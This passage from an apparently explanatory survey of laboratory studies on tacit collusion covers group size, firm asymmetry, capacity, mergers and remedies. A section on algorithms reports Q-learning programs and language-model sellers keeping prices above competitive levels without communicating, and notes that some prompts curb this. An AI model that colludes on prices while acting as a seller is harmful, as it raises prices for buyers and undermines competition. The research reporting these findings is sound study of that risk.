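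Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992) found that pairs of quantity setters with different marginal costs competed harder than pairs with equal costs. *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2008) attributes this to the lack of an obvious way to share the market.

### One stronger firm

Horstmann tested a different kind of inequality in the Karlsruhe price-setting markets. Buyers valued one firm's product slightly more than the others, just enough for that firm to earn 50 per cent more than each rival in the Nash outcome. The 84 participants formed 12 three-firm markets and 12 four-firm markets.

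| Firms | Measure and benchmark | Equal firms | One stronger firm | Estimated fall in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Profit, Nash | 0.61 | 0.32 | 29 | 12 |
| 3 | Profit, competitive | 0.83 | 0.70 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | Price, Nash | 0.61 | 0.33 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 | Profit, Nash | 0.39 | 0.21 | 22 | 10 |
| 4 | Profit, competitive | 0.66 | 0.56 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | Price, Nash | 0.43 | 0.24 | 21 | 9 |

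*Degree of tacit collusion. The estimated falls allow for trends over the rounds, so they can differ from the gaps between the averages.*

On the two profit measures, going from two equal firms to three lowered collusion by 26 and 10 points. Making one firm stronger therefore reduced collusion about as much as adding a third firm. The evidence from prices is weaker because the fall with three firms was not statistically significant.

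It is unclear why unequal firms colluded less. In groups of three, the weaker firms had the most reason to cheat, with a Friedman index of 0.44 each, compared with 0.56 for equal firms and 0.79 for the stronger firm. But relative to their own Nash prices, they competed about as hard as the stronger firm. A dislike of unequal profits might also have undermined collusion, but participants' scores on a questionnaire about sharing money were unrelated to how much they colluded. Nor was the collusive price hard to find, because Horstmann rescaled the choices so that it was 50 for every firm.

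The sessions with a stronger firm took place in summer 2015, after those with equal firms, so differences between the participants could also have contributed.

Cartels do exist among unequal firms. *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures* (Ganslandt, 2012) offers one explanation. If organising a cartel has a fixed cost that falls on its leader, a large firm may be the only one that gains enough to pay it. But if the firms are too unequal, the small ones prefer to leave, so moderate inequality may favour collusion most. This explanation applies to cartels that someone has to organise, and the laboratory sellers had no such cost.

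### When the cheapest seller can't serve everyone

Sellers can also differ in capacity, the most they can supply. Capacity limits weaken price competition even between equal firms, because a seller who undercuts its rivals can't serve all their buyers.

Fonseca and Normann's 2008 markets, like their 2012 ones, had 300 buyers who would each pay up to 100, and sellers had no costs. Suppose two sellers can each serve 201 buyers. If one undercuts the other, the seller with the higher price is left with 99 buyers. It can charge them 100 each and earn 9,900, as much as it would earn by selling all 201 units at about 49. So neither seller has reason to charge less than 49. In the Nash outcome, both vary their prices at random between 49 and 100, and buyers pay 66 on average.

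Extra capacity removes this protection. If each seller could serve 250 buyers, the average Nash price would fall to 33, and if each could serve all 300, it would fall to zero. Spare capacity also lets a cheating seller take more of its rival's buyers, but it lowers the profits both earn once they return to Nash play. In this example, the two effects cancel out exactly, so the critical discount factor is 0.5 for any capacity above 150 and up to 300.

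In *An Experimental Examination of Market Concentration and Capacity Effects on Price Competition*, Ewing and Kruse (2010) varied capacity and the number of sellers. In their 35 markets of two, three or four sellers, prices were higher with fewer sellers and lower with more spare capacity. They conclude that spare capacity makes collusion harder, rather than sustaining it through harsher punishment. But spare capacity can also lower the Nash price, as in the example, so lower prices alone don't show that sellers colluded less.

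### Equal and unequal capacities

Fonseca and Normann kept total capacity at 402 units and varied only the number of sellers and how equally they shared it. The 60 participants formed six markets of each kind. They faced the same rivals for at least 30 rounds, and each round after that had a 5/6 chance of taking place.

| Sellers' capacities | Average Nash price | Critical discount factor | Average price | Degree of tacit collusion |
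|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 32.0 | 0.33 | 64.7 | 0.48 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 48.6 | 0.40 | 43.6 | −0.10 |
| 201, 201 | 66.0 | 0.50 | 78.4 | 0.37 |
| 268, 134 | 83.0 | 0.67 | 73.4 | −0.57 |

*Average prices are from round 11 on. The degree of tacit collusion follows from the prices, with Nash as the benchmark. The article prints a Nash price of 47.9 for the unequal trio, but its formula gives 48.6.*

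The critical discount factor in these markets is the same for every seller and equals the largest seller's share of total capacity. A large seller still earns a good profit when collusion breaks down, because its rivals lack the capacity to serve many of the buyers. Its rivals also earn a good profit, because they can charge more when the large seller does. The threat of returning to Nash play is therefore weaker for everyone. Three equal sellers should find it easier to collude than two, because each has a smaller share of capacity.

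As the theory of collusion predicted, prices were lower when capacities were unequal, by about 12 (standard error 5) across both market sizes, even though the Nash price was higher. But markets with two sellers had prices about 20 higher than those with three, which fits the Nash prices rather than the theory of collusion. Relative to the Nash price, two equal sellers were slightly less collusive than three, though the difference could easily be chance. Having fewer sellers therefore raised prices here without clearly increasing tacit collusion.

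Even the equal sellers may not have been colluding in the usual sense. Fonseca and Normann found that all the sellers in a market charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never twice in a row. The negative scores in the unequal markets seem to reflect both a failure to collude and some sellers' failure to use all the power their size gave them. In the Nash outcome, a seller with a capacity of 268 would charge 100 half the time, but participants in that role did so only 11 per cent of the time.

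The four kinds of market also show what a merger might do. If two of the three equal sellers merged, the new capacities would be 268 and 134. Prices in a market with those capacities were about 9 higher than with three equal sellers, a difference that was not statistically significant. A merger between the largest and smallest of the three unequal sellers would produce the same capacities, but prices in that two-firm market were about 30 higher than with the three unequal sellers. Mergers that produce the same market can therefore look harmless or harmful, depending on how well the original three sellers were colluding.

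Prices averaged 73 when two sellers had the unequal capacities a merger would leave (268 and 134), and 78 when they had 201 each, although this difference was only weakly significant. An authority that approved such a merger on condition that the firms even out their capacities might therefore raise prices. However, the experiment compared different groups of participants, and no sellers actually merged.

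### Why a merger can lose money

In a Cournot market, firms that merge can reduce their combined profit. Three equal firms in the running example each produce 24.75 units and earn about 613. If two of them merge and costs stay the same, the market has two equal firms, each producing 33 units and earning 1,089. The merging firms together earned 1,225 before the merger, so they lose 136. The third firm's profit rises by 476.

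The loss comes from the outsider's response. If the outsider kept producing 24.75, the merged firm could cut its output to about 37 and earn 1,378. But the higher price leads the outsider to produce more, which takes away more than the merged firm gained. Economists call this the merger paradox, after work by Salant, Switzer and Reynolds in 1983. In the running example, when the market starts with three or four firms, a merger is profitable only if it creates a monopoly. With five firms, four have to merge just to break even.

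Buyers lose even when the merging firms do, because the merger raises the price from 25.75 to 34. Reisinger and Zenger show that when Cournot firms have different constant costs, a merger's effect on price depends only on the number of firms and the smaller partner's market share. With demand like that in the running example, the price rises by the smaller partner's pre-merger output divided by the original number of firms, provided the merged firm uses the cheaper partner's production method. For three equal firms, the rise is 24.75/3, or 8.25.

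Profitable mergers may not happen, because a firm can earn more by staying out. If all three firms merged and shared the monopoly profit equally, each would get 817. A firm that stayed out while the other two merged would get 1,089, like the firm that stays out of a cartel in Selten's model. In *The Insiders' Dilemma*, Lindqvist and Stennek (2005) found support for this effect in a laboratory experiment where participants decided whether to merge. Participants also failed to complete some mergers that theory predicted, because these required an unequal split of the gains.

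### What merged firms do

In *The Merger Paradox and why Aspiration Levels Let it Fail* (Huck, Konrad and colleagues, 2007), two firms merged partway through Cournot markets that started with three or four firms. The Nash equilibrium predicted total output well, but the merged firms produced significantly more than their competitors, so their mergers were not unprofitable.

Huck and colleagues explain this by aspiration levels, the profits that firms aim for. In the running example, a merged firm might aim for the 1,225 that its two parts earned in total before the merger. If total output is at the two-firm Nash level of 66, it can earn this by producing about 37 units while the outsider produces 29. The outsider then earns 953, which is less than the 1,089 it would get in the Nash outcome but far more than the 613 it earned before the merger. It also has little reason to produce more, since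 its most profitable response would raise its profit by only about 4.

Huck and colleagues supported the explanation with control experiments, which showed that the same logic applies when a new firm enters a market. A market's history can therefore matter, not only its current number of firms. Two firms that have always been equal have reason to expect equal shares, while a merged firm may expect a larger share than its rival.

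Different expectations could also make collusion harder after a merger. If the two remaining firms shared the collusive output equally, each would earn 1,225. This would double the outsider's original profit but give the merged firm only what its two parts earned before. The merged firm might therefore refuse an equal split, even though that is the obvious choice for two firms with the same costs. Total output stayed close to the Nash level, so there is no sign that merging down to two firms brought much collusion.

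By contrast, cooperation rose sharply when Boczoń and colleagues cut groups from four players to two in repeated dilemmas. Those players remained equals and had only two choices, so they didn't have to agree on how to divide output.

Merged firms may also compete less in ways other than price. *Quality Competition and Hospital Mergers*, a laboratory study by Han, Kairies-Schwarz and Vomhof, found that hospitals with regulated prices provided lower average treatment quality after a merger. Quality stayed above the profit-maximising level, perhaps because participants cared about patients. But it rose when the merger reduced costs enough.

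### Splitting a firm

Authorities can also increase the number of firms by making existing ones sell some of their assets. This differs from the arrival of a new firm, which usually brings extra capacity.

In *Structural versus Behavioral Remedies in the Deregulation of Electricity Markets*, van Koten and Ortmann divided the same power plants among two, three or four producers to separate the effect of extra competition from that of extra capacity. Each producer's marginal cost rose with its output, and it rose faster for producers with fewer plants. The participants were 198 students in Prague, who saw total output but not each rival's output.

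The Nash total was 40 units with two producers, 43 with three and 44 with four. If the fourth producer had brought its own plants, as in Brandts and colleagues' earlier experiment (2008), the Nash total would have been 49. Most of the predicted increase from a new entrant therefore comes from its extra plants rather than competition.

Van Koten and Ortmann compared splitting firms with another remedy, a forward market in which producers can sell some output in advance at a fixed price. A producer gains nothing on those units if the price later rises, so it has less reason to restrict output. In the running example, each unit a firm has sold in advance raises its most profitable output by half a unit. If each firm in a pair has sold 10 units in advance, their Nash total rises from 66 to about 73.

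In the experiment, introducing a forward market increased output more than adding one producer through a split did. Brandts and colleagues had found that a new entrant increased output more than a forward market did, but their entrant also brought extra plants. Le Coq and Orzen (2006) likewise found that going from two to four producers had a larger effect than a forward market, in an experiment with zero production costs. A forward market may therefore increase output more than a single split, but perhaps not more than a large increase in the number of firms.

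## Do pricing algorithms and language models show the same effect?

Firms increasingly let software set prices, and it may respond to extra rivals differently from people. In simulated markets, as in experiments with people, collusion usually falls as the number of sellers rises. One major study suggests that it falls more gradually with software than with people, while another suggests that it falls much more steeply. Results for language models depend heavily on which model sets the prices.

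### How an algorithm learns to set a price

Much of this research builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The sellers in that study were programs that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a row for every combination of prices the sellers could have charged in the last period and a column for every price it could charge now. Each entry was the program's estimate of the present value of all future profit from charging that price after those last-period prices.

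After each period, the program updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. If a price with a score of 5 earns a profit of 0.3 and leads to a situation whose best score is 6, its new score is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7), or 5.15. A price cut that wins buyers now but starts a price war should end up with a low score, because it leads to situations with low scores.

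The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to test it. In the main simulations, it chose at random about 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate.

Calvano and colleagues' "profit gain" is the degree of tacit collusion based on profits, with Nash as the benchmark. It was 0.85 with two programs, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. On the same scale, the Karlsruhe price setters scored 0.61 with three people and 0.39 with four, and groups of four in older experiments scored close to zero. The programs colluded less in larger groups, but four of them still colluded more than four people usually do.

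Part of the programs' decline may come from harder learning rather than a stronger temptation to cheat. With 15 possible prices, each program's table has 3,375 scores when there are two sellers, 50,625 when there are three and 759,375 when there are four. When Calvano and colleagues gave three-seller groups more time to experiment and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose to nearly 0.75.

### Strategy or failure to learn?

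Calvano and colleagues also tested whether prices were high only because the programs had not yet learned to undercut each other. They forced one program in a trained pair to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also colluded far less, as the theory predicts. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 0.16, and rounding in the list of allowed prices could account for most of that.

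Other researchers have found high prices that don't depend on punishment. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison of Q-learning programs without memory. Those that learned what every price would have earned set competitive prices, while those that received only the profit from their chosen price made statistical mistakes and charged more. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they experimented enough.

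Slow learning can also make temporary high prices look permanent. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning methods with each other and with themselves in markets for identical goods. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices, but pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods to do so.

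Not all algorithmic collusion depends on slow learning, however. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned to collude much faster than those of Calvano and colleagues, and that each was then responding optimally to the other. Prices can evidently rise through either strategy or errors in learning. The effect of the number of firms is therefore harder to interpret among algorithms than among people, because adding firms changes how well the algorithms learn as well as what they have to gain.

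### People and programs in the same market

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) put people and Q-learning programs in identical markets. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and the cheapest seller got all 60 buyers, each willing to pay up to 4. The Nash price was 1 and the collusive price was 4. People played in three markets in turn, with new rivals each time, and after each round the market had a 95 per cent chance of continuing.

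| Sellers | People, first market | People, third market | Trained programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.14 (0.38) | 2.84 (0.61) | 3.97 (0.99) |
| 3 | 1.57 (0.19) | 2.40 (0.47) | 2.26 (0.42) |

*Average market prices, with the degree of tacit collusion in brackets, based on prices with Nash as the benchmark.*

Adding a third seller lowered collusion by 57 points among programs but by only 15 among experienced people, and the fall among people was not statistically significant. Two programs colluded almost perfectly, while three colluded no more than three experienced people did. This contradicts the idea that the number of sellers matters less when algorithms set prices. The steep fall may be partly due to the goods being identical, since a seller that cut its price from 4 to 3 would raise its earnings from 120 to 180 in a pair, but from 80 to 180 in a group of three.

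Werner also let people compete against the best-performing program, which charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charged 1. Replacing one of two people with this program made little difference to prices. In groups of three, the average price was 1.86 with no program, 1.32 with one and 2.48 with two, although the difference between none and one was only weakly significant. One program may have lowered prices because, after anyone cheated, it would not return to 4 until everyone had charged 1 in the same round, which two people who can't talk may struggle to work out.

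A different rule had the opposite effect in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021), which tested a tit-for-tat program that answers high prices with high prices and low ones with low ones. Groups of three sellers were more collusive when one of them used the program, but *Hybrid collusion*, an earlier version of the study, found no significant difference in groups of four. Firms that used the program earned less than their rivals, and whether participants knew about the program made no significant difference.

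People may also use a collusive program in ways that reduce collusion. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could let a Q-learning program set their prices, and did so between 45 and 86 per cent of the time. The program colluded more than people did when it played against itself, but prices were lower when participants could use it than when two people set prices themselves.

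### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no training in the market. It receives written instructions (a prompt) and a record of past prices and profits, and replies with its next price. Fish and colleagues (2024) started this line of work in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which placed pairs of GPT-4 sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The sellers were told to maximise long-run profit, and in runs of 300 periods the pairs quickly reached prices above the Nash level. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times.

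*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of sellers from two to five in the same kind of market. All the sellers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small reasoning model that newer models outperform. The prompt gave them a discount factor of 0.95.

| Sellers | Nash price | Collusive price | Average price | Degree of tacit collusion (prices) | Profit gain | Rounds to converge |
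|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 0.26 | 0.36 | Never |

*Ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each number of sellers. The benchmarks and both measures of collusion follow from the demand formula. The price for five sellers is the lowest one charged in round 1,000, averaged across runs.*

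Keppo and colleagues report that prices with two, three, four and five sellers were 22, 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they used the two-seller Nash price of 1.47 as that level in every case. Measured against the Nash price for each number of sellers, the figures are 22, 46, 23 and 15 per cent. Collusion did weaken with four and five sellers, but the reported 3 per cent understates how far above the competitive level five sellers priced.

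Adding a third seller increased collusion, unlike in most human experiments. This may be partly a coincidence, because the collusive price for three sellers is exactly 2.00, a round number that sellers could easily settle on. The convergence times exaggerate how much harder it is to collude in larger markets. A market counted as converged once all its sellers had kept their prices within 5 per cent of one another for 100 rounds, which is harder for five sellers than for two even if they collude equally well.

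Language models can also restrict output in a larger group. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms of unequal size run by GPT-4 kept average prices 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash level. The larger firms restricted output, while the smallest produced more than its Nash output and earned over twice its Nash profit, much like the firm that stays outside the cartel in Selten's model.

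### Four sellers, four models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested inexpensive models from four companies in the four-seller version of the same market. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The results may not hold for the more capable models that all four companies sell.

When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.24 for DeepSeek Flash and −0.15 for GPT-5 nano. This range is much wider than the difference between two and four sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, so the choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. Some groups of four models also collude far more than groups of four people usually do.

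GPT-5 nano scored low because it priced too high, not because it competed. Its average price was 2.62, well above the collusive price of 2.05, so the sellers lost too many buyers to profit from it. Prices were also too high in four of the 20 Gemini markets, which stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half its Nash profit.

Even the successful groups may not have been colluding in the usual sense. Claude always opened at 2.50 and Gemini at 3.00. Both lowered their prices for about 30 rounds, then mostly stopped changing them. After that, they lowered their own prices in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged the collusive price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. High prices seem to have lasted because few sellers tried to undercut, not because the threat of retaliation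 deterred them. If so, extra sellers would matter mainly because any one of them might start cutting prices.

Tacit collusion does not always require high opening prices, though. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that sellers run by an even smaller DeepSeek model colluded tacitly over 300 periods after starting within 5 cents of the Nash price.

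Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. The average profit gain was 0.31 in Lee's mixed markets and 0.40 in markets where all the sellers used the same model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73 because Gemini kept prices high and DeepSeek charged slightly less, which earned DeepSeek more. But with one seller from each company, the profit gain was only 0.02, and half the markets ended near the Nash outcome.

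### Which instructions and information matter?

Most tests of how prompts and information affect pricing have used only two sellers. When Keppo and colleagues told both sellers to care only about immediate profit, the average price fell from 1.80 to the Nash level of 1.47. With one patient and one short-sighted seller, it was 1.62. With two patient sellers, hiding past prices from one of them lowered the average from 1.80 to 1.58.

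They also tested GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from 2025, in five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, which is 57 per cent above the Nash price and well above even the collusive price. By the demand formula, the sellers earned only about 7 per cent more than at Nash, compared with 51 per cent under full collusion. Telling them to avoid collusion cut the price to 1.04, just above cost. But Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which telling pairs of quantity setters not to collude did not work, while outside enforcement did.

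The form of the information sellers receive can matter as much as their instructions. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language models could keep prices high when they saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and chose a new price every round. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically chose a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Given these findings, a prompt or data restriction that works for two sellers may not have the same effect on four.

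It is also unclear whether talking would help larger groups of language models collude as much as it helps people. Fish, Keppo, Lee and their colleagues gave sellers no way to exchange messages. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing public announcements by language-model sellers. Its theory predicts that announcements will carry no information when there are plenty of buyers, and could support collusion only when sellers compete for scarce demand.

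## How far do laboratory results carry over to real industries?

Sellers in these experiments, whether people or programs, compete under rules that a researcher chose. Many of those rules affect how much sellers collude, but they matter for the effect of the number of sellers only if they change collusion more in small groups than in large ones. Larger groups usually collude little anyway, so a rule that discourages collusion will mostly lower it in pairs and make that effect look smaller.

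### How long the game lasts

In theory, people should cooperate less when they know which round is the last. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, tested this with 40 pairs who played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 22 rounds. Ten pairs knew the game would end after round 22, and ten knew only that it would last at least that long. For the rest, the game had a one-in-six or a five-in-six chance of continuing after round 22. Players cooperated 42 per cent of the time with a known ending, 51 per cent with an unknown ending, and 60 and 61 per cent with the two random endings.

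These differences could be due to chance because pairs varied so much. Even when players knew when the game would end, three of the ten pairs cooperated almost every time and three almost never did. The clearest effect was that cooperation fell over the last three rounds only when players knew the ending. The probability of continuing made no difference, although theory predicts cooperation only at the higher probability. In a meta-analysis of dilemmas with a known ending, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that payoffs and other features of the game affect cooperation at the start, even though backward induction predicts that no one will cooperate then.

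Known endings are therefore more likely to prevent some collusion in pairs than to cause the effect of group size. Larger groups also cooperated less when the ending was random, both in Fonseca and Normann's price-setting markets and in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's dilemmas.

In Engel's 2015 meta-analysis, the number of rounds has no clear average effect on collusion. But in the 1,200-round experiments, pairs learned to restrict output while groups of four mostly did not, so short sessions may understate the effect of the number of firms. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), by contrast, found more defection when people expected longer interactions, even when the discount rate was the same.

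### What sellers see and earn

Better information about rivals can widen the gap in collusion between small and large groups. In Fouraker and Siegel's price-setting markets, showing sellers their rivals' profits greatly increased collusion in pairs but hardly changed it in trios. In quantity-setting markets, the same information can encourage sellers to copy an aggressive rival, so the effect may vary by market. Across all experiments, Engel found about 10 points less collusion when sellers received little feedback, but this result disappeared after allowing for similarities between results from the same paper.

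Researchers also adjust how much participants earn in markets of different sizes. Fonseca and Normann changed the exchange rate between experimental money and pounds so that the most a participant could earn was the same in every market. Horstmann instead equalised the earnings from Nash play, so price setters could earn 33 per cent more from full collusion than from Nash play in pairs, 80 per cent more in trios and 129 per cent more in groups of four. Larger groups had a bigger cash incentive to collude, which should have made a number effect harder to find.

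Neither adjustment changes the Friedman index, because both multiply every profit in a market by the same amount. Hanaki and Masiliūnas changed the market itself to keep the index constant, and the difference between pairs and groups of four almost disappeared.

### Can one student stand in for a firm?

In most experiments, one student makes all of a firm's decisions. Real firms often leave such decisions to boards or management teams, as Müller and Tan point out. Teams seem to collude less than individuals when they set prices. *Repeated price competition between individuals and between teams* (Bornstein, Kugler and colleagues, 2008) compared two-firm markets in which each firm consisted of one, two or three people. Prices were significantly higher when individuals competed than when teams did, but the size of the team had no general effect. The way team members were paid also mattered,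 and prices rose over time when each member earned their own asking price.

Raab and Schipper (2004), in *Cournot Competition between Teams*, found little difference between individuals and teams in quantity-setting markets. They ran 24 three-firm markets for 40 rounds. In some, each firm was one person, and in others it was a team of three. Each team member chose an effort level, and the firm's output was the sum of its members' efforts. Average total output was close to the Nash total of 2,245.5 in every version, and slightly higher when team members shared profits equally.

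Raab and Schipper's experiment could hardly have shown teams reducing collusion, because there was little of it to begin with. Raab and Schipper used three firms instead of two to avoid collusion. They also gave participants a calculator that found the most profitable response to rivals' output, which may have drawn both individuals and teams towards Nash play. Because team members chose their efforts separately, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a management team debates a joint decision.

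Engel estimates that collusion is about 21 points lower when groups rather than individuals make the decisions. If this reduction occurs mainly in markets with two firms, experiments with individual students exaggerate how much the number of firms affects collusion. However, the same analysis also suggests that managers collude more than students, and this result is less reliable.

### How many markets are enough?

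Small experiments can easily miss a real difference between three firms and four. In Horstmann's markets with three price-setting firms, the degree of tacit collusion had a standard deviation of about 0.35. If markets with four firms varied as much, an experiment would need roughly 100 markets of each size, or 700 participants, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 0.14. The original Karlsruhe estimate for adding a fourth firm was a fall of that size, based on about 12 markets of each kind. Horstmann therefore warns against treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect, and Schnurr's slightly larger sample did change the conclusion.

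Small samples do not consistently make estimates too high or too low. But a small study is more likely to find a significant effect when chance has exaggerated it, so the significant effects it reports may be overestimates.

Pooling studies gives only partial support for the idea that collusion falls as the number of sellers rises. Across the 657 average results in Engel's analysis, collusion relative to the competitive outcome averaged 56 per cent with two sellers, 44 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. After allowing for similarities among results from the same paper, the difference between two and four sellers was still significant, but the difference between two and three was not.

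### What the laboratory leaves out

In most experiments, a computer plays the buyers and either accepts the lowest price or buys nothing. Real buyers can negotiate or refuse an offer in the hope of a better one. In Engel's analysis, collusion was about 22 points lower when people played the buyers, though this estimate is uncertain. Collusion was 48 points higher when sellers guaranteed to match a rival's price. A real market with four firms could therefore be more or less collusive than a laboratory market with two, depending on how buyers and sellers trade.

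Real firms also often compete in several markets at once. Horstmann had pairs of sellers compete in two identical markets. Some could charge a different price in each, while others had to charge the same price in both. Average prices were higher when sellers could set them separately, although theory predicts no difference. Horstmann suggests that sellers can use prices to signal that they want to collude, and that having several markets makes this easier. The experiment tested only pairs, so it doesn't show whether such signals would help three or four firms collude.

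Long relationships between firms may matter even more. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) argues that tacit collusion in real industries may depend on trust and familiarity built up over many years. Students who meet for an hour in an experiment and play for small sums have little chance to develop either.

### Which mergers worried the European Commission?

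Davies and Olczak studied where the European Commission expected tacit collusion in real industries. They searched more than 2,400 of its merger reports from 1990 to 2004 and found 62 mergers in which it had seriously considered the risk. The Commission intervened in 25 of these, which covered 222 markets. It intervened in 29 markets because it expected tacit collusion and in 89 because of the dominance of a single firm. It did not intervene in the other 104.

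A statistical model based only on the market shares of the two largest firms correctly predicted 79 per cent of these decisions. Always predicting no intervention would have been right 47 per cent of the time.

| Largest firm's share | Tacit collusion expected | Single-firm dominance expected | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Second firm above 35% | Second firm below 18% | Second firm between 18% and 35% |
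| 55% | Second firm above 37% | Second firm below 37% | Never |
| 65% | Never | Always | Never |

*Predictions of the model fitted by Davies and Olczak, using market shares after the merger.*

The Commission evidently worried about tacit collusion mainly when two firms of similar size would control most of a market. This concern matches the laboratory findings that pairs collude more than larger groups and that equal firms often collude more than unequal ones. But it is evidence of what officials believed, not of how the firms later behaved, and the officials may have relied on the same theories that inspired the experiments.

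The Commission had few chances to find tacit collusion among four firms in the 62 mergers. Only 12 markets would have had four firms with more than 15 per cent each, compared with 245 that would have had two. The Commission also became more reluctant to cite tacit collusion. From May 2004 to mid-2007, it did so in only two of the 274 markets in comparable mergers, and in both it also expected competition to weaken without coordination.

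### Why prosecuted cartels are larger

Cartels often have more members than the number effect might suggest. Davies and Olczak found a median of five members and an average of six in 41 cartels that the Commission successfully prosecuted between 1990 and 2006, even though their sample left out cases involving trade associations. Older studies found medians of about seven or eight. Members often differed greatly in size, and only five of the 41 had the kind of market structure in which the Commission expected tacit collusion after a merger.

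These figures are consistent with the experiments, in which larger groups also colluded far more once they could talk. The cartels suggest that communication can also help larger and less equal groups collude in real industries.

We cannot conclude, however, that collusion is most common among five or six firms. Davies and Olczak cite a review by Levenstein and Suslow (2006), which found no clear relationship between cartels and the number of firms. One possible reason is that firms in small markets can collude without communicating, so they do not need to form an illegal cartel. Another is that detected cartels may not be typical of all cartels. Collusion can also affect the number of firms, since high prices may keep weak firms in business.

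A made-up example shows how counting prosecuted cartels could badly mislead us about which markets have more collusion. Suppose there are 100 markets with two firms and 100 with six. Firms collude tacitly in 40 of the two-firm markets and none of the six-firm ones. A quarter of the remaining markets of each size have cartels, which makes 15 two-firm cartels and 25 six-firm cartels. If authorities catch a fifth of the two-firm cartels and two-fifths of the six-firm ones, perhaps because larger cartels have more people who might confess, they will prosecute three two-firm cartels and ten six-firm cartels. Prosecutions of six-firm cartels would then outnumber those of two-firm cartels by more than three to one, even though firms colluded in 55 of the two-firm markets and only 25 of the six-firm ones.

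### What can prices after a merger tell us?

Comparing prices before and after a merger avoids this problem, because researchers can include markets where nobody broke the law. But a price rise does not by itself show that firms have started to collude. In the running example, a merger that reduces four firms to three raises the Nash price from 20.80 to 25.75. If the remaining firms also begin to collude, with a degree of tacit collusion of 0.20, the price reaches 30.70. Half of the increase comes from having one fewer competitor and half from tacit collusion.

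To separate the two, a researcher has to estimate the Nash price after the merger, which requires information about demand and costs. An error in either can look like collusion or hide it. For instance, if the merger cuts costs, the Nash price falls, and a researcher who overlooks this will underestimate how much the firms are colluding.

Engel applied the laboratory evidence to a proposed merger between two British tour operators, Airtours and First Choice. The merger would have left three large firms instead of four, with 32, 27 and 20 per cent of sales. The European Commission objected because of the risk of tacit collusion, but lost in court in 2002. Engel estimates that collusion is about 20 points higher in markets with fewer than four sellers, after controlling for several features of the case, and argues that this supports the Commission.

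That estimate probably overstates the effect of such a merger on tacit collusion. It pools two-seller markets with three-seller markets, although the merger would have left three large firms. Engel's separate averages for three and four sellers differ by 14 points. The estimate also measures collusion relative to the competitive outcome. On that scale, going from four firms to three in the running example adds 10 points even if every firm plays Nash.

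### Is there a number that separates few from many?

Economists who favour experiments argue that only a laboratory can reliably isolate the effect of adding a firm. Real markets with three firms usually differ from those with four in many other ways, including costs, customers and history. Engel accepts that experiments are further from real markets than other kinds of evidence, but considers them the most reliable for identifying causes. Engel recommends looking for agreement between experiments, case studies and data on past mergers.

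Others doubt that any single number of firms can apply across industries. Horstmann quotes Walle and Wambach (2014), who conclude that if authorities must judge each case separately, there is no "magic number". Horstmann adds that experiments usually leave out investment, and that a merger can make firms less equal as well as reduce their number.

The experiments support this objection to a fixed number. Three price setters competed at about the Nash level in several older studies, while four held back considerably in Karlsruhe. Adding firms can reduce tacit collusion in both kinds of market yet leave much more of it in one than in the other. An authority considering a merger from four firms to three therefore needs to know how much the four are already holding back, which it can't infer from the number of firms alone.

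## What do the experiments imply for restraint among AI developers?

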